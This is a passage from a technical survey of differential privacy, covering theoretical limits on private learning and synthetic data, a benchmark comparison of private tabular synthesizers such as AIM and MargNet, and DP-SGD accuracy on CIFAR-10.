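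The limit is much lower, of order d/(ε²n²), if each person's loss curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount (strong convexity). In the example, this is a millionth at ε = 1. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in general, so the matching guarantee for noisy gradient descent doesn't cover it.

Generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, can avoid the dependence on d. Their loss depends on a person's features only through one weighted sum. A random projection can compress the features to r numbers while changing each weighted sum by only about 1/√r, and private training with r parameters adds an error of about √r/(εn). Setting r to εn balances the two errors at about 1/√(εn), whatever d is. This is an improvement when d exceeds εn. The method requires letting the parameters leave the ball. The linear worst case then no longer applies, because a linear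 loss has no minimum without the ball.

### Why accurate synthetic tables can be hard to compute

A table with 100 yes/no columns has 4,950 pairs of columns. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-7, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 400 to each count is enough to publish the marginals for every pair. In a table of a million people, that noise is 0.04% of the total, about the same as the sampling error for a cell that holds a quarter of the population. Noisy two-way marginals therefore lose little accuracy and take little computing time, but turning them into synthetic rows is difficult.

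Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, prove that no efficient private algorithm can always produce a synthetic table whose two-way marginals are all close to the real ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the table's size. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and which most of cryptography relies on. Collecting data from more people doesn't help, as long as the number of people, n, is no more than some fixed power of the number of attributes, d.

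The hard tables in the proof contain digitally signed messages, one per row. An encoding called a probabilistically checkable proof lets anyone check a signature by looking at only a few bits at a time. Every real row passes every check, and the pass rates are statistics about a few columns, so a synthetic table that preserves these statistics must contain rows that pass most of the checks. From one of those rows, an attacker can decode a complete signed message. If that message was in the real table, the algorithm has leaked somebody's record. If it is new, the algorithm has forged a signature, which one-way functions make infeasible.

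*Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to continuous data. A coreset is a set of points that gives nearly the same clustering cost as the real data for any choice of cluster centres. The paper proves that, even for three clusters, no efficient private algorithm can always produce an accurate coreset under the sup-norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate.

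These theorems describe the worst case as d grows, and ordinary tables are easier. A table with 15 yes/no columns has only 32,768 possible rows, so an algorithm can keep a weight for each. With 100 columns there are about 10^30 possible rows, so practical methods preserve only some of the marginals. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm whose running time depends on which marginals are preserved. The time grows exponentially only with the treewidth of a graph that links each query to the columns it uses. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree. A chain of marginals, such as age by education, education by occupation and occupation by income, has a treewidth of at most 2 however long it is. For all pairs of 100 columns, the treewidth is 99.

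A few marginals often determine the rest fairly well. In an example from *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021), sex and school attendance are nearly independent among people with the same labour-force status. Private-PGM, the graphical-model method in that paper, estimated the relationship between sex and school attendance fairly accurately without measuring it. Relaxing the goal also helps, and *Private sampling* (2021) cites efficient private algorithms that preserve most marginals instead of all of them, or that work on typical data instead of every possible table.

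### Preserving the whole distribution

Marginals are a fixed list of statistics. A stricter goal is a small Wasserstein distance, which here means the average distance records have to move to turn the real dataset into the synthetic one. A small distance guarantees accuracy for every statistic that changes gradually with the data.

*Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2022) proves that, for d numerical attributes scaled between 0 and 1, the worst-case distance is at least of order n^(−1/d) under pure DP with a small constant ε. *Algorithmically Effective Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (He, Vershynin and Zhu, 2023) gives a fast algorithm that achieves a distance of order (εn)^(−1/d) for two or more attributes.

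One of the methods in He and colleagues shows where the rate comes from. It divides the space into about εn cubes with sides of (εn)^(−1/d) and adds noise to the count in each. If the data are spread evenly, a cube holds about 1/ε records, which is about the size of the noise. Larger cubes would give the records' positions less precisely, and the counts in smaller cubes would be mostly noise.

The lower bound follows from counting datasets. More than 2n points spaced about n^(−1/d) apart can form exponentially many datasets of n records, each far from all the others. An accurate algorithm has to give each dataset its own set of likely outputs. But any two of the datasets differ in at most n records, so a set of outputs with probability at least 1/2 on one has probability at least e^(−εn)/2 on every other. With more than 2e^(εn) datasets, these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

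For a million people, with the unknown constant set to 1, the rate gives the following distances. The distance between two records is their largest difference in any attribute.

| Attributes | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With 20 attributes the guarantee is worthless, because an algorithm could do as well without looking at the data. If it put every synthetic record at the midpoint of every attribute, it would be off by at most 0.5. More data barely helps, since halving the error with 10 attributes takes 1,024 times as many people. A stricter privacy budget also matters less as the number of attributes grows. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 triples the error with 2 attributes but adds only 12% with 20.

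The theorems measure how well synthetic data reproduce the dataset itself. A non-private copy would have no error, so all of this loss comes from privacy. If the goal is instead to describe a population, some of the error comes from sampling. Boedihardjo and colleagues point out that n random points in the cube are about n^(−1/d) apart. A real sample therefore also describes its population less well as d grows, and at ε = 1 the error from privacy is of the same order as the error from sampling.

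### Structure that reduces the loss

Many useful statistics, such as averages and correlations, vary smoothly with the data. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (Ding, He and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for statistics with k bounded derivatives and data with d attributes, the best possible error is of order (εn)^(−k/d) when k is below d and 1/(εn) when k is above d. The lower bound also covers (ε, δ)-DP, so allowing a small δ doesn't improve the rate, though it does for averages. With 10 attributes and k = 5, the error for a million people at ε = 1 would fall from 0.25 to 0.001. But the guarantee for the paper's algorithm applies only when εn exceeds a threshold, which is above 9.7 million for these values. The algorithm's running time also grows with the 35th power of εn, so the result is far from practical use.

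Real attributes also tend to be related, so many combinations of values never occur in the data. If the data lie near a subspace of s dimensions, the method in *Differentially Private Low-dimensional Synthetic Data from High-dimensional Datasets* (2023) has an error of order n^(−1/s) instead of n^(−1/d). *Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (He, 2026) gets a similar rate for curved shapes with s above 2. It uses PrivTree's adaptive splitting, which doesn't require finding the shape first. *Geometry-Adaptive Mechanisms for Private Synthetic Data* (2026) proves that the exponent 1/s is the best possible.

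For 20 attributes that vary in only three dimensions, the rate for a million people falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The proven guarantee is much weaker, because the bound includes extra factors of d and a logarithm. With the remaining constants set to 1, the full bound in He is 5.8, more than the cube's longest diagonal, 4.5. So the theory gives good reason to expect smaller losses on structured data, but it doesn't yet establish how much smaller at realistic sample sizes. Smaller losses aren't automatic for averages either, since *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (2026) rules out an error independent of d without the covariance, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction.

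### Generating language in the limit

Researchers have studied whether privacy makes language generation impossible or only slower. In a model called language generation in the limit, an adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only new valid strings. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a generator can succeed under pure DP for any countable list of languages, at any ε, even when the guarantee covers its entire stream of outputs. Generation without privacy is possible for the same lists, so requiring pure DP does not rule out any of them.

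Privacy requires more examples. For some lists of k languages, a private generator needs on the order of k/ε strings to succeed whichever language the adversary picked, while a non-private one needs a single string. With 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 strings. The theoretical model requires only that strings be valid, so it does not measure how natural or varied private text would be.

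Identifying the language is harder than generating from it. If one language on the list contains another infinite language, no private algorithm can always identify the correct one. The adversary can reveal the strings that distinguish the larger language so rarely that the algorithm keeps going back to guessing the smaller one. When the strings arrive at random, a private algorithm can identify the language for exactly the same lists as a non-private one.

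## How much do synthetic tables lose?

At ε = 1, the best private synthesizers lose little on ordinary tables. Chen and colleagues tested eight methods on five tables. At this ε, classifiers trained on output from AIM, the strongest method overall, had F1 scores 0.01 to 0.08 below those of classifiers trained on the real data. Classifiers trained on output from TabDDPM, the weakest method, lost 38% to 56% of the real-data score on the same tables. The choice of method mattered more than the privacy budget, since raising ε from 0.2 to 5 never improved AIM's F1 by more than 0.04.

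### From the NIST challenge to AIM

AIM measures noisy marginals and fits a model to them, an approach that first succeeded in a competition. In 2018–19, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offered cash prizes for private synthesizers and tested the entries on data the teams had not seen. Bowen and Snoke (2021) describe the three rounds in *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms*. Two rounds used San Francisco fire department calls, with 32 columns, and one used census records, with 98 columns. Entries based on marginals took the top three places in every round. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real records, came fourth in one round and fifth in another. The organisers could not get a second GAN to run.

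Most of the leading teams picked their marginals by studying public training data with the same columns as the test data. This used no privacy budget, so their scores don't reflect the budget that most data owners would have to use to pick marginals. AIM picks marginals using the private data, and each choice uses some of the privacy budget. Ryan McKenna, whose team won the last round, developed AIM with colleagues at the University of Massachusetts.

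In *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022), the user first lists the marginals that matter, called the workload.

1. Measure every single-column marginal with Gaussian noise, and fit a first model that treats the columns as independent.
2. List the candidates, which are the marginals in the workload and all the smaller marginals inside them. Drop any that would make the model too large for memory.
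3. Privately pick a candidate that the current model fits badly.
4. Count the real records in each cell of that marginal and add Gaussian noise.
5. Refit the model to all the noisy marginals measured so far.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then draw synthetic rows from the model.

Step 3 relies on a score. For a marginal r with n_r cells, it is

q_r = w_r · ( ‖M_r(D) − M_r(p)‖₁ − √(2/π) · σ · n_r )

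M_r(D) holds the real counts and M_r(p) holds the model's counts, so the first term in the brackets is the model's total error on the marginal. The second term is the total error expected from measuring the marginal with noise of standard deviation σ. The difference is how much a measurement should reduce the error. The weight w_r is larger for marginals that share more columns with the workload.

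Always taking the highest score would leak information, so AIM draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε′q_r/2Δ), where q_r is the candidate's score, ε′ sets how much of the privacy budget the draw uses, and Δ is the most that one record can change any score. This draw, called the exponential mechanism, gets about 10% of the budget and the measurements get 90%, because a score sums over a whole marginal and noise distorts it less than it distorts a single cell.

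AIM begins with small, noisy measurements, as if it had to run 16 rounds per column. If a round changes the model's estimate of the chosen marginal by less than the expected noise, AIM halves the noise scale σ for the next round, so each measurement uses four times as much of the privacy budget. With a strict budget this happens early, so AIM runs fewer rounds and measures only small marginals.

AIM refits its model after every measurement, so it can avoid measuring relationships the model already captures. Suppose three columns are always identical. Once the model matches the first column to the second and the second to the third, it also matches the first to the third, and AIM can use its privacy budget on other marginals. A method that picks all its marginals in advance would measure all three pairs.

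The model is Private-PGM, the graphical model from the NIST entry. It divides the columns into overlapping groups, estimates the distribution within each group, and assumes that columns in different groups are related only through the columns that the groups share. This assumption lets it estimate relationships that nobody measured.

McKenna and colleagues compared AIM with earlier methods on six tables, with ε from 0.01 to 100. When the workload was all three-way marginals, PrivMRF had on average 1.3 times AIM's error, GEM 2.3 times and MST 8.4 times. Like AIM, PrivMRF fits a graphical model to marginals that it picks one by one, but it ignores the workload. GEM is a neural method. MST, which was developed from the winning NIST entry, picks all its pairs at once.

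AIM can also calculate an upper limit on the error of each marginal without using more of the privacy budget. In a test on fire department data at ε = 10, all the 95% limits held, but the median limit was 4.4 times the true error for marginals that the measurements covered and 8.3 times for the others.

### Why columns with many values cost more

Each person is counted in only one cell of a marginal, so the cells don't have to split the privacy budget. But each cell gets its own noise, so the total error grows with the number of cells.

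If a budget of ε = 1, at δ = 10^-5, is split equally among 50 marginals of a table with 50,000 records, the conversion from the first section gives a total ρ of about 0.021. *PriTabICL* (Shah, Bramblett and colleagues, 2026) gives the noise for r marginals as σ = √(r/(2ρ)), or about 35 per cell here. Such noise averages 0.8 × 35 = 28 in absolute value. Adding this up over a marginal's cells, halving it and dividing by 50,000 gives the expected TVD error.

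| Marginal | Cells | Average records per cell | Expected TVD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 125 | 0.11 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 2.8 |

The distance between two real distributions can't exceed 1, so a distance above 1 at 100 × 100 means the noise has overwhelmed the data. Setting negative counts to zero and rescaling would bring the distance back below 1, but it could not recover the true values of most cells.

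AIM's score accounts for this. At 100 × 100, the expected noise totals about 277,000 records, while the model's own error can't exceed 100,000, the value it would reach if the real and modelled records never shared a cell. Measuring the marginal would therefore increase the error whatever the data look like. At this noise level, the same is true of any marginal with more than about 3,600 cells (60 × 60). At ε = 0.1, the noise is about 340 per cell, the limit falls to about 370 cells, and even a 10 × 10 marginal has an expected error of 0.27.

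Merging each column's 100 values into 10 bins would bring the error at ε = 1 back to 0.03 but lose all detail inside the bins. Measuring fewer marginals also helps. Shah and colleagues point out that if the only purpose is to predict one column, a synthesizer can measure each feature together with the target and skip the pairs of features. With 14 features, that leaves 14 marginals instead of 105 and cuts the noise by a factor of 2.7.

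### Neural generators

GEM replaces the graphical model with a neural network that turns random numbers into rows. It picks statistics that the network gets wrong, measures them with noise, and trains the network until its output matches the measurements. This training is post-processing, so it can run for as many steps as needed. DP-MERF trains a similar network on a fixed set of statistics. For numerical columns, these are random Fourier features, which are averages of randomly chosen waves over the data. For categorical columns, it uses only the marginals that include the label.

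TabDDPM, a diffusion model, and DP-CTGAN, a GAN, train directly on the records with DP-SGD. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct records from corrupted copies. Under a strict privacy budget, training with DP-SGD has to be short, noisy or both.

The remaining methods in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues adjust a synthetic table directly until it matches the noisy marginals. PrivSyn, which grew out of the NIST runner-up, picks all its marginals at once, then changes rows to fit each one in turn. RAP++ treats the entries of the table as numbers to optimise, and Private-GSD uses a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines rows.

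### Eight methods on five tables

Chen and colleagues gave all eight methods the same binned data and averaged five runs of each at δ = 10^-5. ACSincome and ACSemploy come from a US census survey, Bank from a marketing campaign, Higgs-small from particle physics and Loan from a lender. The table shows the F1 score of classifiers trained on each method's synthetic data.

| Table | ε | AIM | PrivMRF | RAP++ | Private-GSD | GEM | DP-MERF | PrivSyn | TabDDPM | Real data |
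|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSincome | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| ACSincome | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| ACSincome | 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| ACSemploy | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| ACSemploy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
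| ACSemploy | 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Bank | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Bank | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Bank | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Higgs-small | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Higgs-small | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
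| Higgs-small | 5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Loan | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Loan | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Loan | 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

On the two census tables, AIM is within 0.01 of real data at ε = 1 and 0.03 behind at ε = 0.2. It loses more on Bank and Higgs-small. PrivMRF matches or nearly matches AIM at ε = 1 and above, but at ε = 0.2 it is 0.13 behind on Higgs-small.

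A looser privacy budget would recover only part of AIM's loss. AIM trails real data by 0.05 on Bank at both ε = 1 and ε = 5, and by 0.02 on Loan at every budget. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the bins and from patterns that small marginals can't capture.

Fidelity separates the methods further. These are the TVD errors on two-way marginals at ε = 1.

| Method | ACSincome | ACSemploy | Bank | Higgs-small | Loan |
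|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| PrivMRF | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| PrivSyn | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| RAP++ | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Private-GSD | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GEM | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DP-MERF | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| TabDDPM | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Real data | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

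Loan is the hardest table for AIM. Its error there is 0.35 at ε = 0.2, 0.32 at ε = 1 and 0.29 at ε = 5, about three times the 0.10 for real data. Loan has 42 columns, so AIM has to reproduce 861 pairwise relationships. Yet classifiers trained on AIM's synthetic version lose only 0.02 in F1. The synthetic table could therefore be good enough for training a default predictor, but it is too inaccurate for cross-tabulations.

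On every table, PrivSyn's average error on three-way queries at ε = 1 is close to AIM's (0.002 to 0.005, compared with 0.001 to 0.005), but classifiers trained on its synthetic data are among the worst. The F1 of 0.47 on Bank is what a classifier would get by always answering "no", assuming that the F1 is an average over the two classes, because about 88% of the customers in that table said no. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to PrivSyn fitting marginals one at a time, which neglects the relationships between them.

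They tested this by swapping parts between methods. Of four methods for choosing marginals, AIM and PrivMRF gave the best results when the graphical model built the table. When five ways of building the table all used PrivSyn's marginals, the graphical model and the neural generator did best on the two census tables. On the three larger tables, PrivSyn chose too many marginals for the graphical model to handle. AIM's advantage therefore depends on choosing few marginals as well as on fitting them well.

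TabDDPM performs poorly at every privacy budget, although it is among the best synthesizers without privacy protection. Its training loss did not settle under DP-SGD. Diffusion models trained with DP-SGD work for images, and Chen and colleagues suspect that tables are harder because exact values and overall proportions matter more. Results at ε = 5 were not clearly better than at ε = 0.2, so a moderately looser budget would not fix this version. The result comes from a single adaptation of a model designed without privacy in mind, so it doesn't rule out better versions.

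McKenna also co-wrote the benchmark, so it isn't a fully independent test of AIM. Groups without him, including two that were promoting rival methods, have since confirmed that AIM is very strong on ordinary tables.

### Bins and running time

Few of the tables are usable without binning. In Higgs-small, one numerical column has 60,696 distinct values, and a marginal of two such columns would have 3.7 billion cells. Binning numbers and merging rare categories cut the average marginal in Higgs-small and Loan from about 10^8 cells to about 10^3. Chen and colleagues call the error this adds small, at less than 0.003 in query error and less than 0.1 in TVD. But 0.1 would be more than half of AIM's total error of 0.17 on Higgs-small.

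They also compared two kinds of bins on that table at ε = 1. Uniform binning cut every large numerical column into 100 equal intervals, while PrivTree's adaptive splitting produced 6 to 18 bins per column. Each cell below gives the PrivTree result first, then the result with uniform bins.

| Method | F1 | TVD error | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.19 | 690, 18 |
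| PrivMRF | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.19, 0.16 | 15, 7 |
| PrivSyn | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.19, 0.20 | 2, 6 |
| RAP++ | 0.55, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.65 | 71, 37 |
| Private-GSD | 0.50, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.65 | 57, 57 |
| GEM | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.29, 0.55 | 0.4, 6 |

Fewer bins mean less total noise, which helps classifiers a little but makes queries about exact ranges less accurate. For AIM and PrivMRF, the differences are mostly too small to matter. AIM with uniform bins has an F1 of 0.65 here and 0.64 in the main comparison, so a gap of 0.02 is barely larger than the variation between experiments. GEM gains much more. Its TVD error falls by almost half because its network has far fewer values to learn.

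AIM's running time jumps from 18 minutes to over 11 hours because it can measure many more pairs of columns with PrivTree's bins. A pair of columns with 100 bins each has 10,000 cells and is rarely worth measuring, while a pair with PrivTree's bins has at most a few hundred cells. With more pairs measured, the graphical model has to join columns into larger groups, and the work grows with the number of possible combinations of values in a group.

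A looser budget slows AIM down for the same reason. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026) found that AIM took about 60 times as long at ε = 10 as at ε = 1 (*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*). Limiting AIM's memory limits the running time but makes the results less accurate. With the default limit of 80 megabytes, McKenna and colleagues needed nine hours for a 15-column table at ε = 1. Allowing 16 times the memory reduced the error by about 13% but took seven days. Lowering the limit to 5 megabytes cut the time to under an hour but raised the error by about 75%.

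### Have newer methods changed the ranking?

AIM still leads on ordinary tables under a strict budget. Several papers from 2026 build on it, including *PRISMA*, which synthesises data from car sensors, *Differentially Private Paired Table-Image Multimodal Synthesis*, and *Where to Intervene?*, a study of fairness. All three cite earlier benchmarks to justify the choice, so they show how widely researchers accept the ranking but don't test it again. Other methods now beat AIM on very wide tables, tables in which almost every column is related to every other, and tables whose patterns involve many columns at once.

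*GEM+* (Maddock, Cormode and colleagues, 2025) tests wide tables using 2.5 million online advertising records with up to 120 usable columns. The GEM+ method picks marginals the way AIM does but fits them with GEM's neural network. AIM took 129 hours for 60 columns and could not finish with more, while GEM+ handled all 120 in 41 hours. GEM+ was also more accurate where both could run. With 30 columns at ε = 1, its average error on the workload was 0.057, compared with 0.090 for AIM and 0.437 for the original GEM.

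Most of GEM's disadvantage came from details of its training. Tuning the original reduced its error to 0.261, and adopting AIM's way of choosing and measuring marginals gave 0.254 without tuning. Dropping a step that averaged successive versions of the network then cut the error to 0.101, and training on larger batches reduced it from 0.098 to 0.058. Earlier benchmarks had therefore underrated neural generators, at least on data like the one dataset Maddock and colleagues tested. With 40 columns, GEM+ did better than AIM at ε = 0.5 and above but worse at ε = 0.1 and below.

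MargNet, the method in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, also trains a neural network on marginals that it picks one by one. On Adult at ε = 1, AIM still did better, with an F1 of 0.78 against MargNet's 0.76 and a TVD error of 0.03 against 0.07. The error varied by less than 0.005 between complete runs, so chance does not explain the gap. MargNet's main advantage on such tables is its speed, which was about seven times AIM's on average.

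The ranking of the two methods reverses when most columns are strongly related. These are their TVD errors on the paper's artificial tables, in which every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.8.

| Table | ε | AIM | MargNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 columns | 10 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| 30 columns | 2 | 0.209 | 0.198 |
| 30 columns | 10 | 0.161 | 0.132 |
| 50 columns | 5 | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| 50 columns | 10 | 0.163 | 0.121 |

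A graphical model saves privacy budget by treating many columns as unrelated once the values of the columns between them are known. That assumption fails here, and measuring more pairs requires larger groups of columns. If every column has 100 values, a group of three has a million combinations and a group of five has ten billion. With 30 columns at ε = 10, AIM left about 80% of the pairs unmeasured, while MargNet covered all of them. MargNet also did better on real motion-sensor data at ε = 5 and above. It needs a moderate budget to show this advantage, because neither method can measure many pairs under a strict one.

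DP-SGD did no better than before on ordinary tables. DP-CTGAN, which is trained with DP-SGD, was almost useless on Adult, Bank and Loan at ε = 5 and below. It beat every other method on the densely related tables at ε = 0.2 and below, but the paper attributes this and other apparent wins to the other methods' coarse bins.

A weakness of the standard benchmarks is that a synthesizer can do well on them while ignoring every relationship among more than a few columns. Tran and colleagues trained decision trees of different depths on Adult, Bank and other standard tables. Deeper trees were typically less than 1% more accurate than trees of depth two, which can combine only two columns in any prediction.

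In one stress test, the label depends on whether the number of positive features is even or odd, so it can't be predicted without every feature. With five features at ε = 1, classifiers trained on synthetic data from AIM and five other marginal-based methods did no better than guessing. Tab-PE, a method from the researchers who built the test, reached an AUC of 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

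Tab-PE generates synthetic rows without measuring marginals. It starts with random rows, and each real record votes for the synthetic row most similar to it across all columns. Tab-PE then adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the rows with the most votes, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process 15 times. Because each vote compares whole records, it can favor rows that match on a combination of many columns.

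At ε = 1, the accuracy of classifiers on two real tables with such patterns was as follows.

| Training data | Artificial Characters | Person Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Tab-PE | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Private-GSD | 40.4% | 56.5% |
| AIM | 23.2% | 59.5% |

Tran and colleagues chose the two tables because deep trees do much better on them, so the results show what is possible rather than typical. On the standard tables, Tab-PE was about 1% less accurate than AIM, but it ran 28 times as fast in one comparison. All the methods benefited from tuning on real validation data that the stated ε doesn't cover.

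The best private result on Artificial Characters is 31 points below real data, a far larger loss than any of AIM's in the main benchmark. Noise in the votes helps explain this loss. About 7,150 real records vote on 1,000 synthetic rows in the early rounds and 4,000 in the later ones, so each row gets an average of about seven votes at first and fewer than two later. Spreading ε = 1 over 15 rounds requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each row's total. Tab-PE loses 14 points on Person Activity, which has 16 times as many records.

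## How much accuracy do classifiers lose when trained privately from scratch?

Image classifiers lose far more accuracy to privacy than classifiers trained on good synthetic tables. A developer with no public data to start from has to train from random weights. On CIFAR-10, the best networks trained this way with DP-SGD classify about 56% to 64% of the test photographs correctly at ε = 1 and just over 80% at ε = 8. Comparable networks exceed 95% without privacy.

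### Clipping and noise

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds noise to the sum, and each of these distorts the update.

Clipping biases the average gradient because it shortens long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has four examples. Three have a gradient of −1, and the fourth, which the model gets badly wrong, has a gradient of 6, so the average is 0.75. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the fourth gradient shrinks to 1 and the average becomes −0.5, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Training for more steps averages out random noise but doesn't remove this bias.

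A larger clipping threshold C reduces the bias but requires more noise, because the noise is proportional to C (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*). Most of the evidence suggests that noise is the bigger problem. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which a wide range of small values of C worked almost equally well once the researchers had adjusted the learning rate. When C is smaller than every gradient, the clipped gradients differ only in direction, so lowering C further changes nothing if the learning rate is adjusted to match.

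Newer clipping rules have not clearly improved accuracy either. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) collects published results in which one adaptive clipping rule reaches 50.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 55.2% for ordinary DP-SGD, though the papers used different set-ups.

The size of the noise depends on the number of parameters, d. Each coordinate of the gradient gets independent noise with standard deviation σC, so the whole noise vector has a length of about σC√d. After division by the batch size B, its length relative to the clipping norm is

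noise / C ≈ σ√d / B

The average of the clipped gradients is at most as long as the clipping threshold C, and usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples partly cancel. Noise of length C or more is therefore longer than the signal. With a million parameters, a noise multiplier σ of 1 and batches of 256, the noise is about 3.9 times as long as C.

Larger batches reduce this ratio. If the batch grows sixteenfold, to 4,096, while the number of passes through the data stays the same, each step uses sixteen times as much of the data, but there are a sixteenth as many steps. Since ε grows with q√T, σ has to rise fourfold to keep ε constant. The ratio falls from about 4 to about 1.

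But smaller batches also allow more steps over which noise can cancel, and by the same rule this exactly offsets the greater relative noise in each step. Over a whole run, the noise relative to a steady gradient is of order √d/(εN) for N training examples, whatever the batch size, which is the same rate as the lower bound for convex problems. The rule is inaccurate when σ is small, however, because ε then rises much faster than 1/σ, so small batches need more noise than the rule predicts. In the experiments by De and colleagues, accuracy at ε = 8 rose steadily as batches grew from 256 to 16,384, although the largest batches needed more passes through the data.

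### Do larger networks do worse?

De and colleagues found that a larger network can match or beat a smaller one in private training. At ε = 1, their 16-layer network scored 56.8% and their 40-layer network 56.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. At ε = 8, the 40-layer network led by 81.4% to 79.5%. The √d in the formula suggests that larger networks should do worse, since nine times as many parameters means three times as much noise, and for years many researchers therefore used small networks or hand-crafted image features. That reasoning was only partly right. The formula counts noise in every direction equally, but noise in many directions of a large network probably has little effect on its predictions.

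Private training also rules out some standard tools, including batch normalisation, which most image networks use. It rescales each example's internal values using the other examples in the batch, so one record can affect the gradients of all the others, and clipping no longer limits its influence. De and colleagues measured how much accuracy they could recover by replacing batch normalisation and adding other techniques. The table shows the 40-layer network's accuracy at ε = 8 on images held out for tuning.

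| Change, added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Normalisation within each image | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Standardised weights | 71.2% |
| Gradients averaged over 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Weights averaged over successive steps | 79.7% |

More than half of the improvement came from replacing batch normalisation. The final network classified only 81.5% of its own training images correctly. It underfit the training data because the noise is large and the privacy budget limits the number of training steps. Techniques that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, made the private networks worse.

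### CIFAR-10 from 2021 to 2026

Progress since 2022 has been slow. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) still gives the state of the art as 60% accuracy at ε of about 1 and just over 80% at ε of about 8. Tramèr and Boneh reached the first figure in 2021 by training a simple model on hand-crafted features. De and colleagues reached the second in 2022, and another group raised it to 82.5% later that year by adding its own normalisation technique.

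| Method | Year | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, hand-crafted features | 2021 | 60.3% | 69.3% | – |
| De and colleagues, 16 layers | 2022 | 56.8% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| De and colleagues, 40 layers | 2022 | 56.4% | 70.7% | 81.4% |
| TP-TopK, fewer coordinates | 2026 | 64.4% | 71.1% | 72.8% |

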